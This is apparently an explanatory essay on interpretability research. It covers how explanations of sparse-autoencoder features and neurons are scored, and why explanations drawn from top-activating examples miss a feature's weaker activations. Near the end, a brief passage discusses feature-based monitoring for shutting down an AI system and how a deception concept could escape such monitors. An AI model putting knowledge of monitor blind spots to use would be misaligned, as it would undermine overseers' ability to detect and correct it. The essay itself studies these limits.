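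To discover that an explanation is too narrow, an explainer has to test inputs that the explanation excludes. The agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates texts that fit its current explanation and texts that fall just outside it. If the explanation were "*stop* after *don't*", the agent could try "won't stop". The feature would be active on that text, showing that the explanation had to be broadened.

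The agent's score combines the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the feature with the share of neighbouring texts that don't. When the agent started from Neuronpedia's examples, revising its explanations raised this score from 82.1% to 91.4% across 100 features. Han and colleagues' system scored 78.3%. Part of the newer agent's lead is unsurprising because it revises its explanations using the same kind of score that the researchers report.

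Testing texts similar to those an explanation describes works best when the activating inputs still to be found resemble the ones already found. If a feature responds strongly to one topic and weakly to an unrelated one, testing texts just outside the first topic won't uncover the second. Liu and colleagues partly address this by inserting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and recording which ones activate the feature. This search could find "buff" even if no example contained it, but it would miss themes that appear only in longer passages. When the agent started from these probes instead of Neuronpedia's examples, its final score was slightly lower, at 88.5%.

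The whole process, which also examines the feature's effect on the model's output, uses about 758,000 tokens per feature. EleutherAI's explainer used about 1,000 tokens to write an explanation in a single pass. The choice of examples will therefore still matter for an SAE with a million features.

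## Why scores based on top examples miss the error

An automatic score can only reveal mistakes in an explanation that show up in the test texts. Many pipelines take their active test texts from the top of the activation range, where the explainer's examples also come from, so an explanation can score almost perfectly even if it is wrong for most of the inputs that activate the feature.

### Top-and-random scoring

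Many current scores are based on a method that OpenAI published in May 2023. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activations. GPT-4 then read the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations and wrote an explanation of the neuron. To score the explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some test excerpts. The score was the correlation *r* between the predicted and true activations, calculated over the tokens of all the test excerpts together.

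Top-and-random scoring uses a test set of top-activating and random excerpts, for example five of each. Random excerpts alone would represent ordinary text better, but *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that a small random sample may contain no strong activations, real or predicted. If a feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, five random excerpts will all be inactive 99.5% of the time, which leaves the correlation between real and predicted activations undefined.

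The cost of adding the top excerpts is easy to see with the invented feature that responds strongly to 1,000 texts of kind A and weakly to 20,000 of kind B, in a corpus of 100,000. Treat each text as a single number, and suppose the simulator reads the explanation "kind A" and predicts 1 for A texts and 0 for all others. The five top texts are all of kind A, with activations of about 8.5. Five random texts contain one B text on average, so let their activations be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. The mean activation is 4.45 and the mean prediction is 0.5. Multiplying each text's two deviations from these means and adding up the products gives 20.25. The squared deviations add up to 167.2 for the activations and 2.5 for the predictions, so

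$$r=\frac{20.25}{\sqrt{167.2\times 2.5}}\approx 0.99$$

Over all 100,000 texts, the correlation is only 0.52, and the explanation covers 5.6% of the active texts. Five of the six active texts in the test are of kind A, compared with about one in 18 active texts in the corpus. The one B text in the test barely lowers the score because its activation of 2 is small next to 8.5.

The test can also rank explanations in the wrong order:

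| Explanation | Five top and five random texts | All 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Kind A or B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Kind B | −0.20 | 0.72 |

Someone choosing among these explanations by test score would pick the one that does worst on the whole corpus. In about a third of such tests, the five random texts would include no B text, so "kind A" would tie with "kind A or B".

More random texts would help. With 1,000 instead of five, the score for "kind A" would fall to about 0.64. But simulation took a lot of compute. EleutherAI later measured about 24,000 prompt tokens for simulating five examples, compared with fewer than 800 for judging five by detection.

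In OpenAI's released data, scores depend heavily on the contrast between top and random excerpts. For 400 of the neurons, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts the same positive activation for every token in the five top excerpts and zero everywhere else. The rule's average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, which used the explanations.

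Chen also gives a formula that separates the two ways of earning a score:

$$r=\eta\hat\eta\,r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

The between-excerpt correlation compares each excerpt's average true activation with its average prediction. The within-excerpt correlation compares true and predicted activations on individual tokens after subtracting those averages. The term *η*² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between excerpts, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that is constant within each excerpt can score at most *η*, which was 0.288 on these neurons.

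The rule had an unfair advantage because it knew which excerpts came from the top, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 did. The comparison still shows that telling top excerpts from random ones raises the score a lot in this test. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations can make that distinction as well as one that fits the whole range.

In 2023, OpenAI released random samples from several activation quantiles of each neuron, along with top-activating and fully random samples, so other researchers could have scored the explanations on weaker activations too.

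### The "don't stop" feature

Top-and-random scores can also overrate broad explanations. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* notes that this kind of test penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high. According to the 2023 project's credits, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that explanations were too broad.

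*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every instance of "stop" still got a high score. EleutherAI's example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" comes from this case.

The score was high because random excerpts rarely include the cases that the explanation gets wrong. Suppose the invented corpus, in which "stop" occurs 1,000 times and activates the feature 100 times, has 10 million tokens. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens then have only about a 3% chance of containing a "stop" that leaves the feature inactive. If they contain none, the explanation "the word *stop*" can get a perfect score.

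Over the whole corpus, it would do much worse. For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation is approximately

$$r\approx\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

The explanation "the word *stop*" has 10% precision and 100% recall, so its correlation is about 0.32. The narrower explanation "*stop* after *don't*" has 100% precision and 60% recall, so its correlation is about 0.77. If the top excerpts all contain "don't stop", both explanations will usually get a perfect score on the small test.

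Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because their features become rarer and more specific. They also explain that researchers rarely measured precision with GPT-4 because it was extremely expensive. In the invented corpus, GPT-4 would have to read about 110,000 tokens of random text to find ten inactive instances of "stop".

As an alternative that takes less compute, they explained features with short token patterns, which may include wildcards, using an improved version of N2G. A program can check these patterns against a large corpus without a language model. They built each set of patterns from up to 16 active examples, chosen at random rather than from the top, and measured recall on another 16. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right but missed almost half the active examples. A single score could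 easily have hidden that difference. Token patterns can't express most of what an English explanation can, so the method doesn't replace scoring explanations in words.

### What each kind of test text can detect

"Kind A" is too narrow and "the word *stop*" is too broad, and the two errors show up on different texts. The table gives the share of 32-token texts that each explanation classifies correctly, assuming a scorer who applies it perfectly:

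| Test texts | "Kind A" | "The word *stop*" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 100% | 100% |
| Active, chosen at random | 5.6% | 100% |
| Inactive, chosen at random | 100% | 99.7% |
| Inactive, but similar to active ones | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, the similar texts in the last row are B texts that activate the feature too weakly to count as active. In the second, they are texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. The narrow explanation's error shows up only on the random active texts, and the broad one's only on the similar inactive texts.

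Many detection tests use active texts from the whole range but choose inactive texts at random. Such a test would reject "kind A", but it would give "the word *stop*" almost 1.00 and "*stop* after *don't*" only 0.80. The broad explanation would score higher even though nine-tenths of what it covers doesn't activate the feature.

EleutherAI recognised in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. The group tried to find harder ones using neighbouring features, which have similar output directions in the SAE. A text that activates a neighbour but not the feature itself is likely to be a near miss. The first attempt didn't fully account for neighbouring features that are active on the same text, so the group left those results in an appendix.

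EleutherAI also had a language model write sentences to fit 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences did not activate the feature. The explanation may have left out necessary context, but the model may also have written sentences that didn't fit the explanation.

### Features that stay inactive on similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu avoided part of this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activated a feature, the ten strongest and five from a draw that favoured strong activations, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's "sensitivity" is the share of the new texts that activate it. In effect, this measures the precision of an ideal explanation of the examples.

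The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the open model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but some failed despite high explanation scores. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

With only ten texts per feature, some of those 82 results may be due to chance. A feature that responds to 70% of such texts would respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. It would respond to two or fewer only about once in 600 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23 worst cases.

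The generated texts might also have failed to match what the examples had in common. To check, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, mixed with real activating texts and with texts written for other features. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 unrelated. In most of these cases, then, the top examples suggested a concept that the feature only partly covers.

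One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature that activates instead. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, which fits Gao and colleagues' concern about more specific features.

About 6% of the high-scoring features were active on half or fewer of their new texts, so this failure happens but is not typical. That figure may be too low for the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues could only test features with at least 15 activating texts in two million tokens, and they dropped any that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. The study also provides little evidence about weak activations, because its examples were mostly top activations.

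### Why agreement doesn't help

If a human rater and a language model both approve an explanation after seeing only top-activating examples, their agreement can't expose a mistake that comes from the examples themselves, because both judged the explanation against the same texts.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose an explanation either fits the feature's whole activation range or fits only the top. After a rater approves it, the odds are

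$$\frac{P(\text{whole range}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{only top}\mid\text{approval})}=\frac{P(\text{whole range})}{P(\text{only top})}\times\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{whole range})}{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{only top})}$$

In both cases, a rater who sees only top examples sees ten or twenty texts that all fit. The rater is equally likely to approve either way, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Using a hundred raters doesn't change this, because each one adds another factor of 1.

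A single active text chosen at random gives much stronger evidence. If an explanation is as narrow as "kind A" is for the invented feature, the text has only a 5.6% chance of fitting it. If the explanation is right for the whole range, the text is certain to fit. A text that fits therefore multiplies the odds that the explanation is right for the whole range by about 18, and one that doesn't fit rules that out.

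Testing an explanation on new texts doesn't solve the problem if those texts are also top-activating examples. If the explainer gets ten of the invented feature's 20 strongest texts and the scorer gets the other ten, both sets almost certainly leave out the same 94% of active texts. Splitting the examples this way guards against a different error, in which the explainer fits accidental details of its ten texts.

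An experienced researcher might still be suspicious, knowing that weaker activations often look different. That suspicion is sensible, but it changes only the prior odds. The researcher would be just as suspicious of a feature that stands for one thing, because its top examples look the same.

Agreement between different scores is also limited evidence that an explanation is correct. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. The group treated this as a sanity check and said it didn't regard simulation as the ground truth. It also reported that all three methods favour recall over precision. They could therefore easily agree on an explanation that is too broad.

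### Scores for random features

The BERT study found that people saw patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. Two later studies examine whether automatic scores for SAEs have the same weakness.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features per SAE. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. For the smaller models, the random versions scored lower. As a control, they replaced the trained model's input with fresh random noise at every token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

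A random network can still have features that are easy to describe. Unless its input is noise, the same token always enters as the same vector, and an SAE can learn to detect it. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to activate on one or a few tokens, even in late layers, while features in trained models became less tied to particular tokens. An explanation that names a single token may be right for the feature's whole activation range and deserve its high score, but it would be a mistake to take that score as evidence that the network had learned something interesting. The researchers say only that average scores can't establish this. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

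The study offers little evidence about weak activations in particular. Its explanations came from top-activating examples. The fuzzing test counts any activation above zero as active, but the main results combine all activation levels, so they don't show whether trained and random models differ more for weak activations than for strong ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE in their random baselines. Explanations scored 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. GPT-4o mini wrote each explanation from up to 15 top-activating sequences. The test used 50 active sequences of varying strength and 50 random inactive ones, so it also covered weaker activations.

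An average accuracy of 0.87 on such a test means that the explanations covered at least 74% of the active sequences on average, so the high scores can't come from the strongest examples alone. Explanations that are too broad could still have passed, because the inactive sequences were random.

The baseline that came closest to the trained SAEs was only partly random. Each feature's output direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction, but the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, was trained without this kind of constraint. So it isn't very surprising that such features respond to recognisable kinds of text.

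The baseline with a frozen random encoder is a closer counterpart to the random directions in BERT. It trained only the activation thresholds and the output directions, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The scores do seem to distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, even though they barely distinguish learned output directions from mostly random ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that near-equal scores limit what a high score can establish about learning in the decoder, even if the score measures something reproducible.

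Korznikov and colleagues ran this comparison only once, on 200 features per SAE, so a gap as small as 0.03 could change somewhat if they repeated it. The result for the frozen encoder is harder to attribute to chance.

### How much the test set determines the score

The way a pipeline prepares its test texts can also reveal the answers. Neuronpedia describes its fuzzing score as using active texts from different quantiles, and inactive texts with random tokens highlighted in the same proportion. But when Chen reconstructed the highlighting in about 1,000 stored tests of GPT-2 features, the inactive texts had an average of 3.6 marked tokens and the active ones had 1.9. A rule that counted marked tokens, and was given the number in the inactive texts, was right 96.9% of the time when active and inactive texts had equal weight, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations.

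Simulation tests on Neuronpedia's stored examples have a different flaw, which is that the position of the strongest activation is predictable. Each example is a 17-token window, and in 91% of them the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that predicts an activation only on that token gets an average correlation of 0.73, again without using any explanation.

Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and removing the difference hardly changed the score of the one model Chen retested. When Chen cut the windows at random positions, a scoring model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.33 when given the right explanations and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. So the explanations do contain information, but a score of 0.7 or 0.8 means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that ignores them on the same texts.

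Even when the procedure stays the same, a feature's score can depend heavily on which texts the test happens to include. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote explanations from each feature's ten highest-activating sentences and repeated the process on four corpora: the Pile, C4 (another large collection of web text), Wikipedia and computer code. In a second experiment, they stayed with one corpus and drew five different sets of ten examples from the 100 strongest. The table gives the consistency of the features' relative scores (1 is perfect, 0 is none):

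| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Examples drawn | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Examples drawn | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 |

Some of the variation between corpora may be legitimate, because a feature can have a clear role in code and none in an encyclopedia. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 no more than chance would predict.

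The differences between random draws are harder to justify, since the model, features and corpus were the same. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five draws, while the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. One feature got nearly identical explanations each time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Every draw came from a feature's 100 strongest examples, so scores can be unstable even among top activations.

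Each corpus in this study contained only 10,000 short excerpts, so the explainer was sometimes shown every active example of a feature. This happened for 115 of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, because each had fewer than ten activating excerpts. For more common features, the explainer was shown only the strongest examples, and the main detection test also took its active texts from the top ten, along with ten random inactive texts for comparison. Averaging over many repetitions would make such a score more stable, but it still couldn't be used to detect an explanation that fails on the weaker activations.

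## Whether the weaker activations matter

A name that fits only a feature's strong activations would do little harm if the weaker ones hardly affected the network. Researchers disagree about whether this is true. Some argue that a feature should be named for its strong activations because they change the output most. Others argue that a feature is more than its top examples, and that such a name misleads anyone who uses it to interpret weaker activations.

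### From activation to output

The argument for strong activations holds best in a one-layer model like the one Bricken and colleagues studied. An SAE rewrites the internal state as a sum of fixed output directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Apart from any final rescaling, only linear steps lie between this state and the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. Feature *i* therefore adds *f*ᵢ**w**ᵢ to the logits, where *f*ᵢ is its activation and **w**ᵢ is a fixed list of weights, one per token. An activation of 8 favours the same tokens as an activation of 2, but four times as strongly.

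The predicted probabilities depend on activation even more steeply. If removing the feature changes the prediction only slightly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions (a standard measure of how far they differ) is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,f_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{w}_i)$$

The variance here is across the tokens in the vocabulary, each weighted by its predicted probability. On otherwise similar inputs, an activation of 8 would then matter 16 times as much as one of 2.

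In a deep model, nonlinear layers sit between the feature and the output. A weak activation can push a later neuron past its threshold, and a very strong one may have no more effect than a moderate one if a later component is already at its limit. It is still reasonable to guess that strong activations matter most, but this no longer follows from the architecture. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) assert it for Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They also report that rounding weak SAE activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But that error grows roughly with the square of the activation removed, so it would be small for weak activations even if later layers relied on them heavily.

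Tigges and colleagues reported more direct evidence in November 2026. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks (called experts), and the test covered the neurons in those experts. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd.

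This is good evidence that the model can do without most weak activations, but "weakest" here means weaker than other neurons on the same token. An activation that is moderate for its neuron can still be among the strongest on a given token, and so be kept. The top 3% is also much larger than any list of examples. Over 10 million tokens, a neuron's top 3% contains 300,000 tokens, and a list of 40 shows one in 7,500 of them.

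The 92.2% figure also depends on the model and on which neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so each prediction still drew on many activations. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%, once the count includes a shared expert that processes every token and that they had left untouched.

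### Weighting examples by activation

Even if each weak activation does little, weak activations far outnumber strong ones, so a fair comparison has to account for both strength and number. Cammarata and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this in *Curve Detectors* (2020), which studied a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to detect curves at one orientation. Cammarata drew a fixed number of images from each activation band and, without seeing the activations, sorted more than 800 of them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images with no curve.

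The strongest activations were reliably curves. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and a chart showing how often each activation level occurs has no visible strong activations at all. The researchers therefore plotted each level's contribution to the neuron's average output:

$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\int a\,p(a)\,da$$

The height of the plot at activation *a* is *a*·*p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the density of *a*. An image with an activation of 400 therefore counts as much as four images with an activation of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

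The researchers call the measure conservative because some later steps give high values even more weight. Max pooling, for example, passes on only the largest activation in each small area of the image. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the neuron. When they traced which parts of an image had driven the neuron, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata hadn't classed as curves. So the true share is probably above 55%, though they don't estimate how much of the other 45% such images account for.

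Activation weighting reduces the importance of the weakest examples without giving much to the top list. The active values of this neuron follow an exponential distribution, in which high activations become rarer at a steady rate. For a feature with exactly that distribution and 10,000 active inputs, the shares are:

| Active inputs | Share of total activation | Share of squared activation |
|---|---|---|
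| Weaker half | 15% | 3% |
| Strongest tenth | 33% | 60% |
| Strongest 40 | 2.6% | 8.7% |

The squared column better approximates the effect on predictions in a one-layer model. Under either weighting, someone who reads the strongest 40 examples has seen less than a tenth of the weighted total.

Weighting texts by activation doesn't always make a name based on the top examples accurate, either. The invented feature that responds strongly to 1,000 A texts and weakly to 20,000 B texts has a total activation of about 6,000 on A and 40,000 on B. A texts therefore supply about 13% of the total, or 27% if we square the activations first. An A text activates the feature three times as strongly as a B text, so A texts could supply most of the total only if B texts were less than three times as common. B texts are twenty times as common, so the feature is mostly about B even after weighting.

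The Arabic-script feature does much better. Its label fits 81% of the active tokens before any weighting. Weighting by activation can only raise that figure, because the label fits better at higher activations and the weakest band, where it fits worst, then counts for very little.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known dispute over a feature's name concerns one that Templeton and colleagues found with an SAE of about 34 million features. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To see how far the name holds, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations for relevance. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, set out the four levels of the scale, which amount to:

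| Score | How the feature's description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the context near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

Strong activations scored highly throughout, but scores fell as activations weakened. The feature activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues chose this feature because its meaning was straightforward, so it is probably a favourable case.

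A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same graph. It argues that the median text that activates the feature is rated "irrelevant", and that the name fits only very high activations, which it puts at under 10% of the total. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is true in extreme cases but describes water poorly.

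The 10% is a rough estimate made by eye. The claim about the median needs less precision, since it holds as long as more than half of the activations lie where scores of 0 predominate. Readers who browse the feature's examples may find the graph less alarming than they should. According to the post, Anthropic showed samples from evenly spaced activation intervals instead of deciles, which favours strong activations. The post recommends that Anthropic print the share of activations each sample represents beside it.

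In a reply below the post, a research colleague of its author agreed that one shouldn't interpret a feature from its maximum activations, but proposed weighting by activation, as the curve study had done. The result would depend on how much stronger the activations that fit the feature's name are than the rest, which neither of them reports. If 10% of the activations fit the name, they must average nine times the strength of the rest to supply half of the total activation. At twenty times, they would supply 69%.

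Templeton and colleagues offer several reasons why relevance might fall, including interference between features and a slightly wrong name. They also suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, in which case the name would be right. If a tenth of the maximum meant a 10% chance that the text concerned the bridge, we should expect nine in ten such texts to be about something else. This can account for an irrelevant text only if the bridge was still plausible at the highlighted word, as it might be in a passage about San Francisco but wouldn't be in one about vacuum energy. The relevance scale doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures what the text is about and not what the model could have expected.

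### What a threshold costs

If the feature's name fits only its strong activations, one remedy is to ignore the weaker ones. In the discussion below the post, its author suggested treating the feature as inactive until it reached about 50% of its maximum. This would remove the noise, and a reader could still tell from the highest activations that the model was strongly representing the bridge.

The invented feature shows the trade-off. Its highest activation is 9.2, so half the maximum is 4.6.

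| Threshold | Texts above it | Share that are A | A texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,827 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 1,432 | 68% | 2% |
| 4.6 | 1,012 | 91% | 8% |
| 5 | 868 | 97% | 16% |
| 6 | 501 | 99.9% | 50% |

A threshold of 4.6 turns a very poor detector of A texts into a good one, because nearly all the A texts have high activations. For many real concepts, a high threshold would miss many of the examples. In the curve study, the neuron was weakly active or inactive on most of the images that Cammarata classed as curves, because strong activations were so rare. Labelling errors probably account for part of this, so the researchers chose not to publish a recall curve. Goldberg and colleagues studied labelled surfaces and materials, and found that a strict threshold missed at least 60% of a concept's tokens on average.

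Choosing a threshold therefore requires knowing what the weaker activations contain, which a list of top examples doesn't show. As an easy check for missed cases, the post proposes searching a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation at each occurrence. If the feature were often inactive on that phrase, no threshold could catch those cases. A similar check would be to count how many tokens have any feature above half its maximum activation. If few do, hiding the weaker activations would leave most of the text with no explanation.

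The threshold also changes only what the researcher sees, and the network's next layer still receives the weaker activations. For the invented feature, a cut at 4.6 hides about 86% of the total activation from the researcher.

### Steering, monitoring and tracing circuits

How much the weaker activations matter depends on how the feature is used. Steering depends least on the accuracy of the feature's name. To steer a model, a researcher sets the feature's activation by hand, which adds the feature's output direction to the model's internal state whatever the input is. According to the post, Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest activation for its demonstration. The model then talked about the bridge, which shows that the output direction has the effect the name suggests, at a strength that ordinary text never produces. This result does not show which texts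 activate the feature weakly.

Monitoring requires a more accurate name, because the name has to fit the inputs that activate the feature. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system when a "code error" feature activates too often. If the feature is also active on many things that aren't errors, the system will shut down for no reason, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

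Shone and Dunlap tested neurons, selected partly from their top-activating passages, for both steering and monitoring. The neurons steered open models about as well as methods that require training. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results fit the idea that names based on top activations suit steering better than monitoring. But the classifiers learned from labels and the neurons didn't, so this isn't a clean test.

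In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues examined feature explanations written by OpenAI's o4-mini together with steering, using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. The feature that performed best, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". When they increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

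Ronge and colleagues also wrote sentences for each of the four relevance levels and found that both the highest and the average activation rose from level to level. This replicates the Anthropic result only in part, because Templeton and colleagues tested in the opposite direction, starting from activations and asking how relevant the texts were. A feature could easily pass Ronge and colleagues' test even if the median text that activates it is irrelevant, provided unrelated texts are common enough. The invented feature would pass, because an A text activates it more than a B text does.

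A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was actually active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". Steering exposed the mistake only because someone had already thought of coffins and chosen a funeral prompt. Steering with coffee prompts alone would have seemed to confirm the label.

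Another of their features, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also strongly active on photographic exposure, and suppressing it affected both meanings. Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this label, because it is wrong about strong activations too. The researchers say they picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such failures are easy to find in a public SAE, but not how frequent they are.

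Weaker activations matter most for tracing a circuit, which means working out how features in one layer produce those in the next. The colleague who replied to the LessWrong post gave the example of a later feature that adds together the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only strong activations would understand the later feature when the bridge feature is strong, but not when both inputs are weak. These errors can add up, because twenty weak inputs of 0.5 contribute as much to a sum as one strong input of 10, and names based on top-activating examples might be wrong for all twenty.

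The same reply raises the possibility that a concept such as deception might have no strongly active feature of its own, but arise when several features with other names are weakly active together. This matters for safety because someone reading only names and strong activations would miss the concept. The reply also mentions evidence against this for code errors. When Anthropic switched off its code-error feature on faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced. If weak activations of other features had carried the information about the error, switching off that one feature shouldn't have had this effect.

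### How far down the new neuron studies went

The late-2026 case for readable neurons rests mainly on strong activations, as its proponents partly acknowledge. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. In small samples examined more closely, about 97% didn't look like arbitrary mixtures when strongly active. Cammarata reports that including weaker activations usually adds related things and seldom makes a neuron unreadable.

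That would be a mild error, quite unlike the invented feature's. But an interpreter can call many things "related". The Titanic neuron's weak activations on steam engines make sense, yet they would be false alarms in a monitor for mentions of the Titanic. Some activations that seemed unrelated were better explained by the neuron often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

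Tigges and colleagues found that a model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is a weak test of whether a description is too broad. They also report that, for high activations, replacing neurons' activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off. They summarize their results as showing that short descriptions capture a neuron's *important* firings, which is a narrower claim than saying the descriptions fit whenever the neuron is active.

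In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons write to the output, and find that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. That finding doesn't show whether the weaker activations matter, because a neuron's output is its activation times one fixed vector. Apart from a change of sign, it writes in the same direction at every strength, so its output could be consistent even if the neuron is weakly active on texts that its name doesn't cover. The automated description of when their "John" neuron activates doesn't mention John.

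Nobody has yet settled how the 90% estimate would change under a fixed rule for counting weak activations. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the claim at the end of November 2026.

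## Drawing examples from the whole activation range

An explainer can describe a feature's weaker activations only if it sees some of them. Researchers use several methods to choose examples, all loosely called sampling from the whole range, and the method strongly affects the explanation. Even a well-chosen set can be too varied to describe in one phrase, and it provides no information about texts where the feature is inactive.

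### Four ways to choose the examples

The invented feature from earlier responds strongly to 1,000 A texts and weakly to 20,000 B texts. It is active on 17,827 texts, of which 5.6% are A. Suppose the explainer's prompt has room for about 20 examples. There are four common ways to pick them:

1. Top: sort the active texts by activation and take the strongest 20.
2. Random: draw 20 active texts, giving each the same chance.
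3. Deciles: sort the active texts, cut the list into ten groups of equal size, and draw two at random from each.
4. Intervals: cut the activation range into slices of equal width and draw two at random from each. With slices from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on up to 9, this gives 16 texts.

On average, the explainer would see:

| Design | A texts | B texts | Chance of seeing no A text |
|---|---|---|---|
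| Top | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Random | 1.1 | 18.9 | 32% |
| Deciles | 1.1 | 18.9 | 20% |
| Intervals | 8.4 | 7.6 | 0% |

Random and decile sampling have the same averages because they give every active text the same chance of being chosen. If there are *N* active texts, each decile holds *N*/10 of them, and drawing two from each decile gives every text a chance of 2 ÷ (*N*/10) = 20/*N*, the same as in a random draw of 20. Decile sampling only reduces the variation between draws, which helps explain why Paulo and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two methods.

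An explainer that sees only the top examples can only conclude "kind A". It would probably conclude "kind B" from a random or decile sample, which describes the feature as a whole better. If the sample contains an A text, its activation will be around 6 while most of the others are near 2, so a careful explainer might notice that the strongest example is different. But the usual prompt lets the explainer skip uninformative examples, and it could easily skip one odd text in 20.

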